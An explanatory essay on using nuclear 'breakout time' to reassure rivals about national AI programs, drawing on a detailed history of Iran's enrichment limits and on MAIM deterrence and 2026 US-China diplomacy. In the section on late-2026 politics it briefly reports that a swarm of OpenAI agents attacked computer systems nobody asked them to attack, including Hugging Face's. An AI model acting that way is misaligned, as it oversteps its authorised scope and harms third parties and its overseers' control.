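# Breakout time as a measure for reassuring rivals about national AI programs

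## What is breakout time, and why apply it to AI?

Breakout time is the time a program would need to reach a stated threshold if it stopped observing limits and used all its resources. The term comes from efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran wanted to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for one bomb, so that other governments would have time to respond if Iran abandoned the deal. Some writers now propose a similar standard for national programs that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

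A government that fears what a rival will do with a new technology can act now or wait. Acting now, whether by airstrike, cyberattack or an agent inside the program, risks a war over a fear that may be wrong. Waiting carries little risk as long as the government could still act later. It becomes dangerous when the rival could complete the last steps of development before others could detect it and respond effectively.

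Suppose a program is twelve months from the threshold, and its rival would need four months to organise an answer and make it work. The first eight months are the response window, the part of breakout time in which discovery still allows an effective answer. If the rival's intelligence services expect to notice a dash within three months, the rival can reasonably wait. If breakout time falls to five months, the window shrinks to one month, and detection that takes three months comes too late. Waiting is then reckless, even though nobody's intentions have changed.

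### Terms from the nuclear debate

The *threshold* is the capability that the rival fears the program will reach. In the nuclear case it is usually one bomb's worth of material, which the International Atomic Energy Agency puts at 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For AI, one candidate is a system that can improve itself without people. A breakout time is meaningful only for a specified threshold, since a program may be weeks from one capability and years from another.

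A state *breaks out* when, for example, it expels the inspectors and uses every centrifuge it owns to enrich uranium for a bomb. *Sneak-out* means reaching the threshold through hidden facilities, for example by enriching uranium in a tunnel that no inspector has seen while the monitored plant runs as usual. An estimate that counts only declared centrifuges does not cover sneak-out.

A *preventive attack* is force or sabotage that a state uses to stop a rival from gaining a capability later. The standard example is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no bomb. *Reassurance* means giving a rival good reason to believe it can safely refrain from attacking, as a state does when it ships its enriched uranium abroad and lets inspectors count what is left. A promise alone is weaker, because a government can drop it overnight but needs months to replace the uranium. Breakout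 time appeals to diplomats because it ties reassurance to steps that take time to undo.

### Terms from AI

Developers *train* a modern AI model by using software to repeatedly adjust billions of numbers, called *weights*, until the model does well on large amounts of data and practice tasks. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough chips can run the model. *Compute* means either the computing work of training or running AI, or the stock of chips that does this work. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same performance. For example, 10,000 chips that are each twice as fast as an H100 count as 20,000 H100-equivalents.

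*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a given amount of compute produces. If researchers find a training method that yields an equally good model with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled, and a program with the same chips is closer to the threshold. Uranium enrichment has at most a weak parallel, because enriching a kilogram to a given level will take the same separation work next year as it does today.

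The last term is *automated AI research*, in which AI systems design and test better AI systems. It has already begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, so he can see this work from the inside. Unlike a hall of centrifuges, a program that uses automated AI research could speed up in the middle of a breakout.

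### Why a rival might attack an AI program

All of this matters mainly if governments see foreign AI programs as more than ordinary commercial competition. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) argues that they will. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their thesis Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

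The argument starts from the familiar view that states watch their power relative to others because no higher authority keeps them safe. Superintelligence, which the three define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would upset the balance of power more than any single weapon could, because its owner could speed up all later military research. They distinguish two degrees of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could escape nuclear deterrence, for example by finding every missile submarine and mobile launcher or by building a defense that stops whatever its adversaries fire back.

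A bid for superintelligence therefore threatens other states even if the state making it keeps control of its AI, because its rivals would then be at its mercy. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. Hendrycks and his co-authors think rivals could interfere relatively easily, through covert operations that degrade a training run, cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on data centers. They conclude that rivals will answer any aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, that states expecting this will hold back, and that the major AI powers are already in this position.

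That conclusion is a prediction about how governments will behave, and it relies heavily on the comparison with nuclear weapons. The comparison is weakest on timing, which matters most here. A state can retaliate after a nuclear attack, using submarines built to survive it. Sabotage must come before the rival reaches the threshold, because a state that already held a strategic monopoly could presumably prevent it or punish it. A government that plans to rely on sabotage must therefore keep estimating how close its rival is, and if it cannot tell, it has a reason to strike early. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this danger, writing that the mere pursuit of a breakthrough could tempt rivals "to act before their window closes".

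Deterrence of this kind also requires reassurance, because a government will hold its program back only if it expects restraint to keep the program safe. If it expects sabotage either way, it may as well race and hide what it can. Its rival, in turn, can reward restraint only if it can recognise it. The measures that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes for keeping MAIM stable go some way toward this. They include clearly communicated escalation ladders, so that each side knows which step will bring which response, data centers far from cities, and transparency into what happens in those data centers. But the paper also calls defining escalation thresholds a "wicked" problem, meaning an open-ended one in which each attempted solution can create new difficulties. Looking inside a data center shows a rival what the chips are doing today, but not how much time would remain if the owner changed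 course tomorrow. Breakout time is an attempt to estimate that remaining time.

Timing is no less important if sabotage is harder than the thesis requires. It may be harder, since copies of weights fit on storage drives and a state that expects an attack can spread its chips over many sites. A rival whose sabotage works slowly or unreliably needs more warning, and should be more nervous about a short breakout time.

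### The politics of late 2026

In September 2026 the people building these systems began asking to slow down. Amodei's essay gave two reasons: the acceleration already described, and an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly an employee's access, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, by Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day that the pace was too fast. Martin thought the companies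 saw themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. Two governments that fear each other's programs face the same problem, and one might also use force against the other.

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. The American text calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese text an "AI" dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both and explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's name for AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors use the word more narrowly. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) judged that the summit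 had produced no major breakthroughs, but reported that the two sides would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

Trump preferred voluntary measures at home. On September 29 he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) described the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

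Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Before the trip, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump agreed to the incident channel in September but was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead. The dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump spoke against global regulation of AI and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards in a television interview that both leaders wanted humans involved in every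 military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought new American curbs on AI chips were straining the truce.

At the end of November, Amodei returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for laws that would slow it. He proposed, among other things, a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. This is meant to prevent a chain in which each model builds its successor with no human involved. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, responded the next day with *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the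 Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland welcomed the waiting period but thought it far too little. He argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international deal.

In a model by Lifland's group, a 60–90 day waiting period applied to every improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day version that Anthropic has agreed to try would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Postponing a pretraining run (the first, largest stage of training) by six weeks while research continued would delay full automation by only two or three days, an estimate Lifland suspects is slightly low. All of these figures are medians, and at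 least the first two have very wide ranges around them.

These figures measure delay, meaning how much later a company reaches the threshold if it obeys the rule. Breakout time is how long the company would take to reach the threshold once it stops obeying. A waiting period may cause a long delay but leave a short breakout time, because the company keeps all its chips and staff and has a stronger model ready to use. To reassure a rival, a government would have to ask for limits that take time to reverse.

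The terms that Washington and Beijing have announced include no such limits and no breakout-time standard for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported that the Shenzhen meeting produced an agreement to establish minimum guardrails, but that phrase doesn't specify a threshold or a warning period. Either government may privately estimate how fast the other could move, but a shared standard would require them to agree on a threshold and on limits that keep each program short of it. Without those limits, a program's breakout time is just its ordinary schedule at full speed.

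## How was Iran's one-year figure calculated?

The 2015 nuclear deal was an agreement between Iran and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In April 2015, the White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* put Iran's breakout time at two to three months and said the deal would extend it to at least a year, for at least ten years. Officials used secret and very detailed models, but anyone can roughly reproduce the one-year figure by dividing the enrichment work Iran still needed for a bomb by the work its centrifuges could do in a year.

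### The target and the work it takes

The target was 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, calls this a *significant quantity*, the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". Iran would need 27.8 kg of weapons-grade uranium to reach the target, since that material is about 90% uranium-235.

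The value is a convention for planning inspections. It allows for losses in manufacturing, but some experts think a bomb needs far less material. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed cutting the value to about an eighth, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

Natural uranium is 0.711% uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride, a gas, so that the heavier molecules drift outward and the gas near the centre becomes richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers connect many in *cascades* that pass the richer gas from stage to stage. A cascade splits its *feed* into an enriched *product* and a depleted remainder, called *tails*.

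Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). The standard formula, which SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* explains, is:

SWU = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms, and each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in that material. V is the *value function*. It is zero when the mixture is half uranium-235 and rises as the mixture gets closer to pure uranium-235 or to none, so the formula measures how much better sorted the uranium is after enrichment than before.

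Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% from natural uranium and leaves 0.4% uranium-235 in the tails. Since no uranium-235 disappears, the plant must take in 288.1 kg of feed and discard 287.1 kg of tails. The value function is 1.76 for the product, 5.47 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed. The work required is the product and tails values minus the feed value, each multiplied by its mass. Using unrounded figures, that is 1.76 + 1,571.40 − 1,402.74, or 170.42 SWU. Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute, a think tank, reports the same number from a spreadsheet by Richard Garwin, the physicist who designed the first hydrogen weapon test.

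The total for 27.8 kg is about 4,730 SWU. A plant that extracts more U-235 from its feed, leaving 0.3% in the tails, needs less uranium but more work, about 5,360 SWU. The usual round figure of 5,000 SWU is between the two.

### From work to months

Iran's standard machine was the IR-1, a first-generation centrifuge. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's inspections department, put its average output at 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. Iran was then running about 9,000 of them. At 1 SWU each, they would do 9,000 SWU a year, so 5,000 SWU would take 0.56 years (5,000 ÷ 9,000), or between six and seven months. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 machines, which would take just under a year to do the same work (5,000 ÷ 5,060).

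At 0.75 SWU per machine, the same division gives about nine months for 9,000 machines and about sixteen for 5,060. The result depends heavily on the output assumed for each IR-1, and the two sides used different values. The United States estimated 0.9 to 1.0 SWU and Iran used 0.66, according to Heinonen and Henderson in the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*. At Iran's value, 5,060 machines would need a year and a half to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. The lower value also suited Iran in the talks, since weaker machines were an argument for keeping more of them.

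Heinonen and Henderson suspected that the truth was higher than either value. They took a remark by the head of Iran's atomic agency to mean about 1.3 SWU, and concluded that breakout could take seven or eight months. Division alone gives nine months, so they presumably also counted some enriched uranium. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, a reply to critics of the deal, defended 1 SWU on the grounds that it was in line with eight years of operation, and that Iran had little reason to run its machines below capacity because it had wanted to build up a large stock quickly.

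Different inputs can also lead to the same answer. The Wisconsin Project, a group that tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, assumed a smaller bomb with 16 kg of uranium in its core, which takes about 4,000 SWU. It also assumed weaker machines, each producing 0.79 SWU a year, so it also got one year for 5,060 centrifuges. Agreement between two estimates is therefore weak evidence that either used the right inputs.

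### Enriched uranium as stored work

The calculations so far start from natural uranium, but Iran also had partly enriched uranium, and most of the work of enriching uranium to bomb grade comes early. Natural uranium contains about 140 kg of uranium-238 for each kilogram of uranium-235. At 3.67% enrichment, the highest level the deal allowed, 26 kg of that remains. At 20% only 4 kg remains, and at 60% two-thirds of a kilogram.

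The table shows this for one significant quantity, assuming 0.4% tails and 5,060 machines that each provide 1 SWU a year. The separative work figures in the first three rows come from Garwin's spreadsheet, and the figure in the 60% row was calculated with the same formula.

| Starting material | Uranium needed as feed | Work remaining | Share of work already done | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
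| Natural (0.711%) | 8,000 kg | 4,730 SWU | 0% | 11 months |
| 3.67% | 760 kg | 1,760 SWU | 63% | 4 months |
| 20% (19.75%) | 130 kg | 490 SWU | 90% | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 42 kg | 120 SWU | 97% | 9 days |

These are ideal times that don't allow for rearranging the cascades or for breakdowns. Still, they show that a country with a stock of low-enriched uranium has already done part of the enrichment work. A country with a few centrifuges and a large stock can therefore be closer to a bomb than one with many centrifuges and no stock.

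The deal caps Iran's stockpile for this reason. The European External Action Service's *Annex I*, the text of the nuclear limits, allows Iran no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to at most 3.67%, or the equivalent in other chemical forms, for 15 years. Iran had about 10,000 kg of low-enriched uranium when the White House published its parameters. About two-thirds of the hexafluoride's weight is uranium, so the cap comes to 203 kg of uranium, about a quarter of the 760 kg in the table. Using the full 300 kg would save Iran roughly 800 SWU, or nearly two months of work for 5,060 machines.

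Neither the limit on centrifuges nor the limit on enriched uranium would have produced a one-year breakout time by itself. If Iran had cut down to 5,060 centrifuges but kept its old stock of enriched uranium, its breakout time would have been about four months by this idealized calculation, or 2.9 months by the Wisconsin Project's. If it had given up all its enriched uranium but run all 18,000 of its IR-1 centrifuges, Heinonen estimated that it would have needed about three months.

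The permitted stock also shows that the close match between 5,000 SWU and 5,060 machines is partly luck. Subtracting the 800 SWU brings the simple estimate down to ten months. *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, by David Albright and Sarah Burkhard of the Institute for Science and International Security, emphasizes that real cascades perform worse than ideal ones, which lengthens the estimate again. Albright and Burkhard corrected the ideal formula using computer simulations of Iran's cascades and records of its machines' performance. They got 12.4 months for January 2016, when the limits took effect.

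### How a larger stock removes a step

Albright and Burkhard expected Iran to enrich uranium in four steps, using a process that A. Q. Khan's program developed in Pakistan. The steps go from natural uranium (0.7%) to 3.5%, then to 20%, to 60% and finally to weapons grade (90%). Low-enriched uranium has already been through the first step, which takes the most work. But if Iran has too little of it for a whole bomb, it must make up the shortfall by running natural uranium through all four steps. With about 1,250 kg of 3.5% material, or 900 kg of 4.5% material, it can skip the first step and use all its cascades for the other three.

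Iran came to that point in early 2020, having begun to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, after the United States withdrew. In February 2020 it held 1,113 kg of hexafluoride that Albright and Burkhard considered suitable for a breakout, but they did not know its exact enrichment level. If the average was 4.5%, Iran could already skip the first step and was 3.1 months from a bomb's worth. If it was 3.5%, Iran was about 140 kg short and needed 4.6 months. They took the middle, 3.8 months. (The longer figure includes about three weeks of setting up and the shorter one none, so the real gap is about a month.)

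At this point Iran had enough feed to enrich into material for one bomb, but news reports said it had "enough" uranium for a bomb, which made it sound as if Iran already had the bomb material. Beyond that point, more uranium of the same enrichment does little to speed up the first bomb, though it shortens the time to a second.

### Could Iran bring back its stored centrifuges?

The deal let Iran store the centrifuges it took out of service instead of destroying them. About 12,000 IR-1s and 1,000 of the more powerful IR-2ms went into storage under constant IAEA monitoring. Critics asked why a country racing for a bomb would leave them in storage. In early 2015, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* objected that the one-year estimate assumed Iran would add no machines for a year after expelling inspectors.

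Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, made the best-known version of this argument that June in *The New York Times* and put the real breakout time at three months. He laid out his arithmetic in the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*. A bomb might need only 13 kg of weapons-grade uranium instead of 27 kg, which cuts twelve months to six. Iran could turn part of its 20%-enriched uranium from solid back into gas, which cuts six to four. Reinstalling the stored centrifuges, starting with the IR-2ms, removes only one more month, although the stored machines got much of the attention.

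Most of the difference comes from the smaller bomb. Kuperman compared a small-bomb estimate for the deal with a large-bomb estimate for the period before it, and so concluded that the deal gained almost nothing. This is unfair to the deal, because if 13 kg is enough, Iran was also about twice as close to a bomb before the deal as the official two to three months implied. His point about 20% uranium was reasonable when he wrote, but the final text came out eight days later and largely addressed it. Iran had to make this material into reactor fuel plates, send it abroad or dilute it, and for 15 years it could not run a plant to turn fuel plates back into gas.

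The reply published by Brookings agreed that Iran would try to use its spare centrifuges, but noted how long installation had taken before. Iran had installed slightly more than 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and another 6,000 in the year after. A breakout with all the spares would mean installing about 13,000 at once, and careless work tends to wreck centrifuges. Graham Allison and Gary Samore, in the Belfer Center's *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw*, added that Iran would probably have taken the stored machines apart and would need weeks or months to reassemble them. Both replies stressed that inspectors would notice immediately. Kuperman answered that he was describing an open breakout, in which Iran would expect to be seen. Early detection gives other governments more time to respond but doesn't slow the installation.

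The Brookings reply also opposed destroying the spare centrifuges, because Iran would then have demanded factories to make replacements for machines that wore out. A legal centrifuge industry would have made an illegal one harder to spot.

These arguments are convincing for the IR-1s but much less convincing for the IR-2ms. Albright and Burkhard credited each IR-2m with about 3.6 SWU a year, so 1,000 of them would add roughly 70% to the output of the 5,060 machines the deal allowed. They assumed Iran could reinstall all 1,000 within three months. Including the IR-2ms cuts their breakout estimate for the start of the deal from 12.4 months to seven or eight. They also report that senior US Energy Department officials told one of them more than once that the government had assumed the IR-2ms would stay in storage when it calculated its figure.

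Kuperman was therefore wrong about three months, but the official one-year figure depended on Iran leaving its best available machines unused. In 2016 the head of Iran's atomic agency said that Iran could restore its full earlier capacity in 45 days. Heinonen found this claim plausible in the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*. It is hard to reconcile with Iran's earlier pace, although reinstalling finished machines should be quicker than building and installing new ones.

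### Building the bomb, and hidden plants

The year ended when Iran had enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, in the form of gas. Iran would then have to turn the gas into metal, shape the metal into a bomb core and assemble the core with explosives and a detonator. The IAEA estimates that converting compounds of highly enriched uranium into metal parts takes one to three weeks, assuming that the necessary plants exist and the rest of the bomb is ready. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) cites former American officials who thought building a weapon could take about a year, and a leaked Israeli estimate of about two years.

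Counting only the time needed to produce the uranium made sense because enrichment needs large halls of machines that inspectors can watch. A team could design and assemble the bomb itself in ordinary buildings, perhaps years in advance. The deal banned some of this work, such as computer simulations of nuclear explosions, but Albright and Burkhard thought that outsiders might not detect such work until Iran tested a bomb.

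A single bomb is also an odd goal, because a country with one untested weapon has invited an attack without gaining much of a deterrent. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* calls it highly improbable that Iran would break out to build just one, and building several would take more uranium and more time.

Sneak-out is the more serious omission. American intelligence agencies judged that if Iran decided to build a bomb, it would more likely use secret facilities than declared ones, according to the same appendix. Iran had already built one enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain without declaring it. Albright and Burkhard estimated that a hidden plant with 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges, fed with low-enriched uranium from elsewhere, could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in about 3.1 months. The deal addressed this danger through inspections, including monitoring of uranium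 ore and centrifuge parts.

### Why one year?

The calculation shows how many centrifuges correspond to a one-year breakout time, but it cannot show that a year is the right amount of warning. The Wisconsin Project's *What Does a One-Year Breakout Really Mean?* traces the first prominent mention of the one-year standard to a January 2014 interview with Samore, who had recently left his post as White House coordinator on weapons of mass destruction. He said that a year's notice would be more than enough time to destroy the facility and that the White House would probably accept such a deal.

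Robert Einhorn, a former State Department adviser, proposed a shorter minimum of six to twelve months, according to Common Dreams' *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (2014). By October 2014, Secretary of State John Kerry was calling a year the minimum.

The one-year figure is usually justified by adding up the time each step of a response would take. Inspectors must detect the violation, governments must agree that it happened, and then sanctions, or military force if sanctions fail, must have time to work. Heinonen thought that the IAEA would notice an open violation within about two weeks and that its board would need another week or two to act. If Iran tried to hide the violation, laboratory analysis of samples and follow-up tests would take at least three months, and Iran could prolong the argument beyond that.

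On those numbers, a year leaves a useful margin for a military strike. But Robert Goldston, a Princeton physicist whom the Wisconsin Project quotes, called it "illusory" to expect new sanctions to change Iran's mind within a year. So in practice the standard relied on the threat of force, although American officials did not always say so.

In March 2015, a reporter asked a senior American official why the figure was one year rather than nine months or fifteen. According to PJ Media's *What's the Diplomatic Breakout Time for Stopping an Iranian Bomb?* (2015), the official first said it was a long time ago, then referred to "very complicated calculations" based on classified information. Those calculations may have singled out twelve months, but from the public record, a year looks more like a round number that was long enough for a military response and that Iran might accept.

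### What made the figure calculable

Despite these disputes, governments could calculate the number and largely agree on it. *Senior Administration Officials Discuss Iran Nuclear Talks (Excerpts)* (Iran Watch, 2015) reproduces a briefing in which an American official said that the six powers had each analysed the proposals with their own models, without sharing how the models worked, and had got "remarkably similar results".

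They could do so partly because the target was a fixed physical quantity. Experts disagreed about whether a bomb needs 25 kg of uranium-235 or much less, but anyone who preferred another number could put it into the same formula.

The machines' output was also fairly well known. By 2020 the IAEA had published more than a decade of data on the IR-1, and the United States reportedly had its own cascade of IR-1s for testing its assumptions. The deal called for an agreed procedure to measure the performance of the IR-1 and two newer models. Iran's most advanced centrifuges had no such record, which is one reason estimates became less certain once Iran began using more of them.

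Inspectors could count the centrifuges and weigh the uranium. The deal gave them daily access to the Natanz plant on request, continuous monitoring of the stored centrifuges, and instruments that measured enrichment levels on site. On July 1, 2019, the IAEA reported that Iran's stockpile had reached 205.0 kg of uranium, above the cap of 202.8 kg.

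## Did the one-year standard reassure Iran's rivals?

The one-year standard reassured Iran's rivals only partly, and only for a few years. Iran kept to the 2015 deal's limits until mid-2019, and while it did, official estimates put its breakout time at about a year. The United States left the deal in 2018 anyway. In June 2025, when breakout time had shrunk to less than a week, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. They attacked again in February 2026, when inspectors had not seen those plants for eight months and nobody outside Iran could calculate its breakout time.

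### From a year to a week

Iran's estimated breakout time was two to three months in 2013, before an interim agreement froze part of its nuclear program. At the time, Iran held about 200 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 20%, which the Arms Control Association describes as nearly enough feed for one bomb. Iran diluted or converted that material under the interim agreement, and the limits in the 2015 deal lengthened its breakout time to about twelve months.

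President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and brought back American sanctions. He objected that the deal left out Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad. He also said that even if Iran complied fully, it could soon be on the verge of a breakout, and he called the deal's expiry dates unacceptable. In January 2019 his director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, still estimated breakout time at about a year, because Iran was still observing the limits.

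Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, one step at a time, and told the IAEA in advance. By June 2020 it was enriching uranium to 4.5% with more than 6,100 IR-1s and several hundred advanced centrifuges, and estimates of its breakout time ranged from three to six months. The Arms Control Association read this as pressure on the other parties to deliver sanctions relief, because Iran could still reverse the steps. In 2021 Iran went much further, ending the extra monitoring that the deal required and starting to enrich to 60%.

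Officials soon described breakout time in days. *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, collects the American estimates from this period, which make up the later rows of the table.

| Date | Iran's program | Published breakout time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Stock of 20% uranium, more than 10,000 IR-1s running | 2–3 months | Arms Control Association |
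| 2016 to mid-2019 | Within the deal's limits | About 12 months | Arms Control Association |
| June 2020 | Enriching to 4.5%, stock far over the cap | 3–6 months | Arms Control Association |
| March 2022 | Enriching to 60% | As little as 1 week | Congressional Research Service |
| May 2025 | Large stock of 60% uranium | "Probably less than one week" | Congressional Research Service |
| Since June 2025 | Plants bombed, stock unverified | Unclear | Congressional Research Service |

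Once Iran's breakout time was down to one week, it could barely fall further, so it no longer reflected changes that rivals cared about. The IAEA estimates that by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten bombs if enriched further, but its breakout time would have been nearly the same with only enough for two.

State Department officials also concluded that if Iran had returned to every limit in the deal, its breakout time would have lengthened but no longer reached a full year, because Iran had learned to run more sophisticated centrifuges. Shipping out uranium and dismantling centrifuges would not have erased that experience. Without it, according to the former intelligence official Eric Brewer, Iran would probably have used less efficient machines in a breakout.

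### The critics and their answers

The Foreign Policy Research Institute listed seven problems with the one-year figure before negotiators finished the deal. The list is less one-sided than its title suggests, because it includes the point that a single untested bomb would be of little use to Iran. The institute concluded that the official "two months" figure made the danger look more urgent than it was, and so made a mediocre deal look acceptable.

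Most of the other problems meant that breakout might take less than a year. Iran might quickly reconnect its disabled centrifuges, as North Korea had done with equipment it had agreed to disable. It might have thousands of uncounted centrifuges. It could also gradually exceed a cap on enriched uranium by inventing technical delays at the plant that was supposed to convert the surplus, and the stock would already be large by the time other governments were sure of a violation.

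The record is mixed. The cap proved hard to exceed gradually without detection, since inspectors caught the first breach while it was still tiny. But uncounted centrifuges became a bigger worry than in 2015, because after February 2021 the IAEA no longer had the deal's special monitoring, and each year without it made estimates of Iran's total centrifuge stock less reliable.

The institute also thought the official breakout estimate was based on the wrong plant. It expected Iran to break out at Fordow, which might survive even American bombs, rather than at Natanz, which aircraft could easily destroy. The deal addressed this concern by banning enrichment at Fordow for 15 years. Iran resumed enrichment there after the deal broke down, and American bombers struck the site in June 2025. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged every enrichment plant known to be operating, so Fordow gave Iran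 less protection than the institute had feared.

The institute's last objection was that more time is not obviously better. It argued that the United States or Israel would need only a few weeks to bomb the plants, and that diplomats were unlikely to change Iran's mind once a breakout had begun, however long they had. A government that expected an immediate strike might also be less tempted to start. The institute was right about the bombing, which took twelve days in 2025. But a threat to strike at once works only if the attacker correctly recognises a breakout, and a year gives it time to find out whether a missing container of uranium is evidence of one or a clerical error.

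### Capability, intent and hidden plants

The Arms Control Association, which supported the deal, also criticised the measure. It pointed out that every country has a breakout time, and that the number measures what a country could do, not what it has decided to do. Between 2019 and 2020 Iran's breakout time fell from twelve months to between three and six, yet American agencies saw no decision to build a bomb. Iran later spent more than three years about a week away from having enough material for a bomb, and in 2025 American intelligence still judged that it was not building a weapon.

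Governments that distrust Iran can reply that they watch capability because intentions can change in a day and judgements about them are fragile. An American threat assessment in 2024 said that Iran was not undertaking the key activities needed for a testable device. The Congressional Research Service notes that other assessments from 2024 and 2025 omit that phrase. Readers outside the agencies could only guess what the omission meant. Evidence about capability and evidence about intent are best used together. A rival can tolerate doubt about intent if the breakout time is long, but otherwise has to depend on intelligence that may be wrong.

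The one-year estimate had a more basic gap because it did not cover sneak-out, the production of bomb material at a secret plant. The deal's defenders answered that inspectors and intelligence services would notice such a plant. They may have been right, since neither the IAEA nor the US government has publicly described evidence that Iran is producing bomb material covertly.

The one-year standard is much harder to justify now. On June 12, 2025, the day before the first bombs fell, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors had still not entered the plant in November 2026, when the IAEA told its members that it was "increasingly concerned", according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Outsiders also worry about another site, Pickaxe Mountain, which Trump has repeatedly threatened to bomb, according to Al-Monitor's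 *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

### The expiry dates

The most politically powerful objection was that the one-year breakout time would not last. After year 8 of the deal, Iran could start making parts for advanced centrifuges. After year 10, in January 2026, the cap of 5,060 centrifuges would lapse. Barack Obama, whose government negotiated the deal, said in a radio interview in April 2015 that by about year 13 Iran's breakout time could shrink almost to zero.

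Iran's breakout time depended heavily on the type of centrifuge it used. By a rough calculation, if Iran had replaced its 5,060 IR-1s one for one with IR-2ms and kept to the 300 kg cap on enriched uranium, its breakout time would have fallen from about a year to less than three months, where it stood before the deal. The deal provided for a slower change in the same direction.

Supporters could answer that the cap on the stock and the 3.67% ceiling ran until year 15, that some monitoring of ore and centrifuge parts ran for 20 years or more, and that negotiators would have had a decade to agree on something further. They could also point out that without the deal, breakout time fell to a week by March 2022, nearly four years before the first limits on enrichment capacity were due to end.

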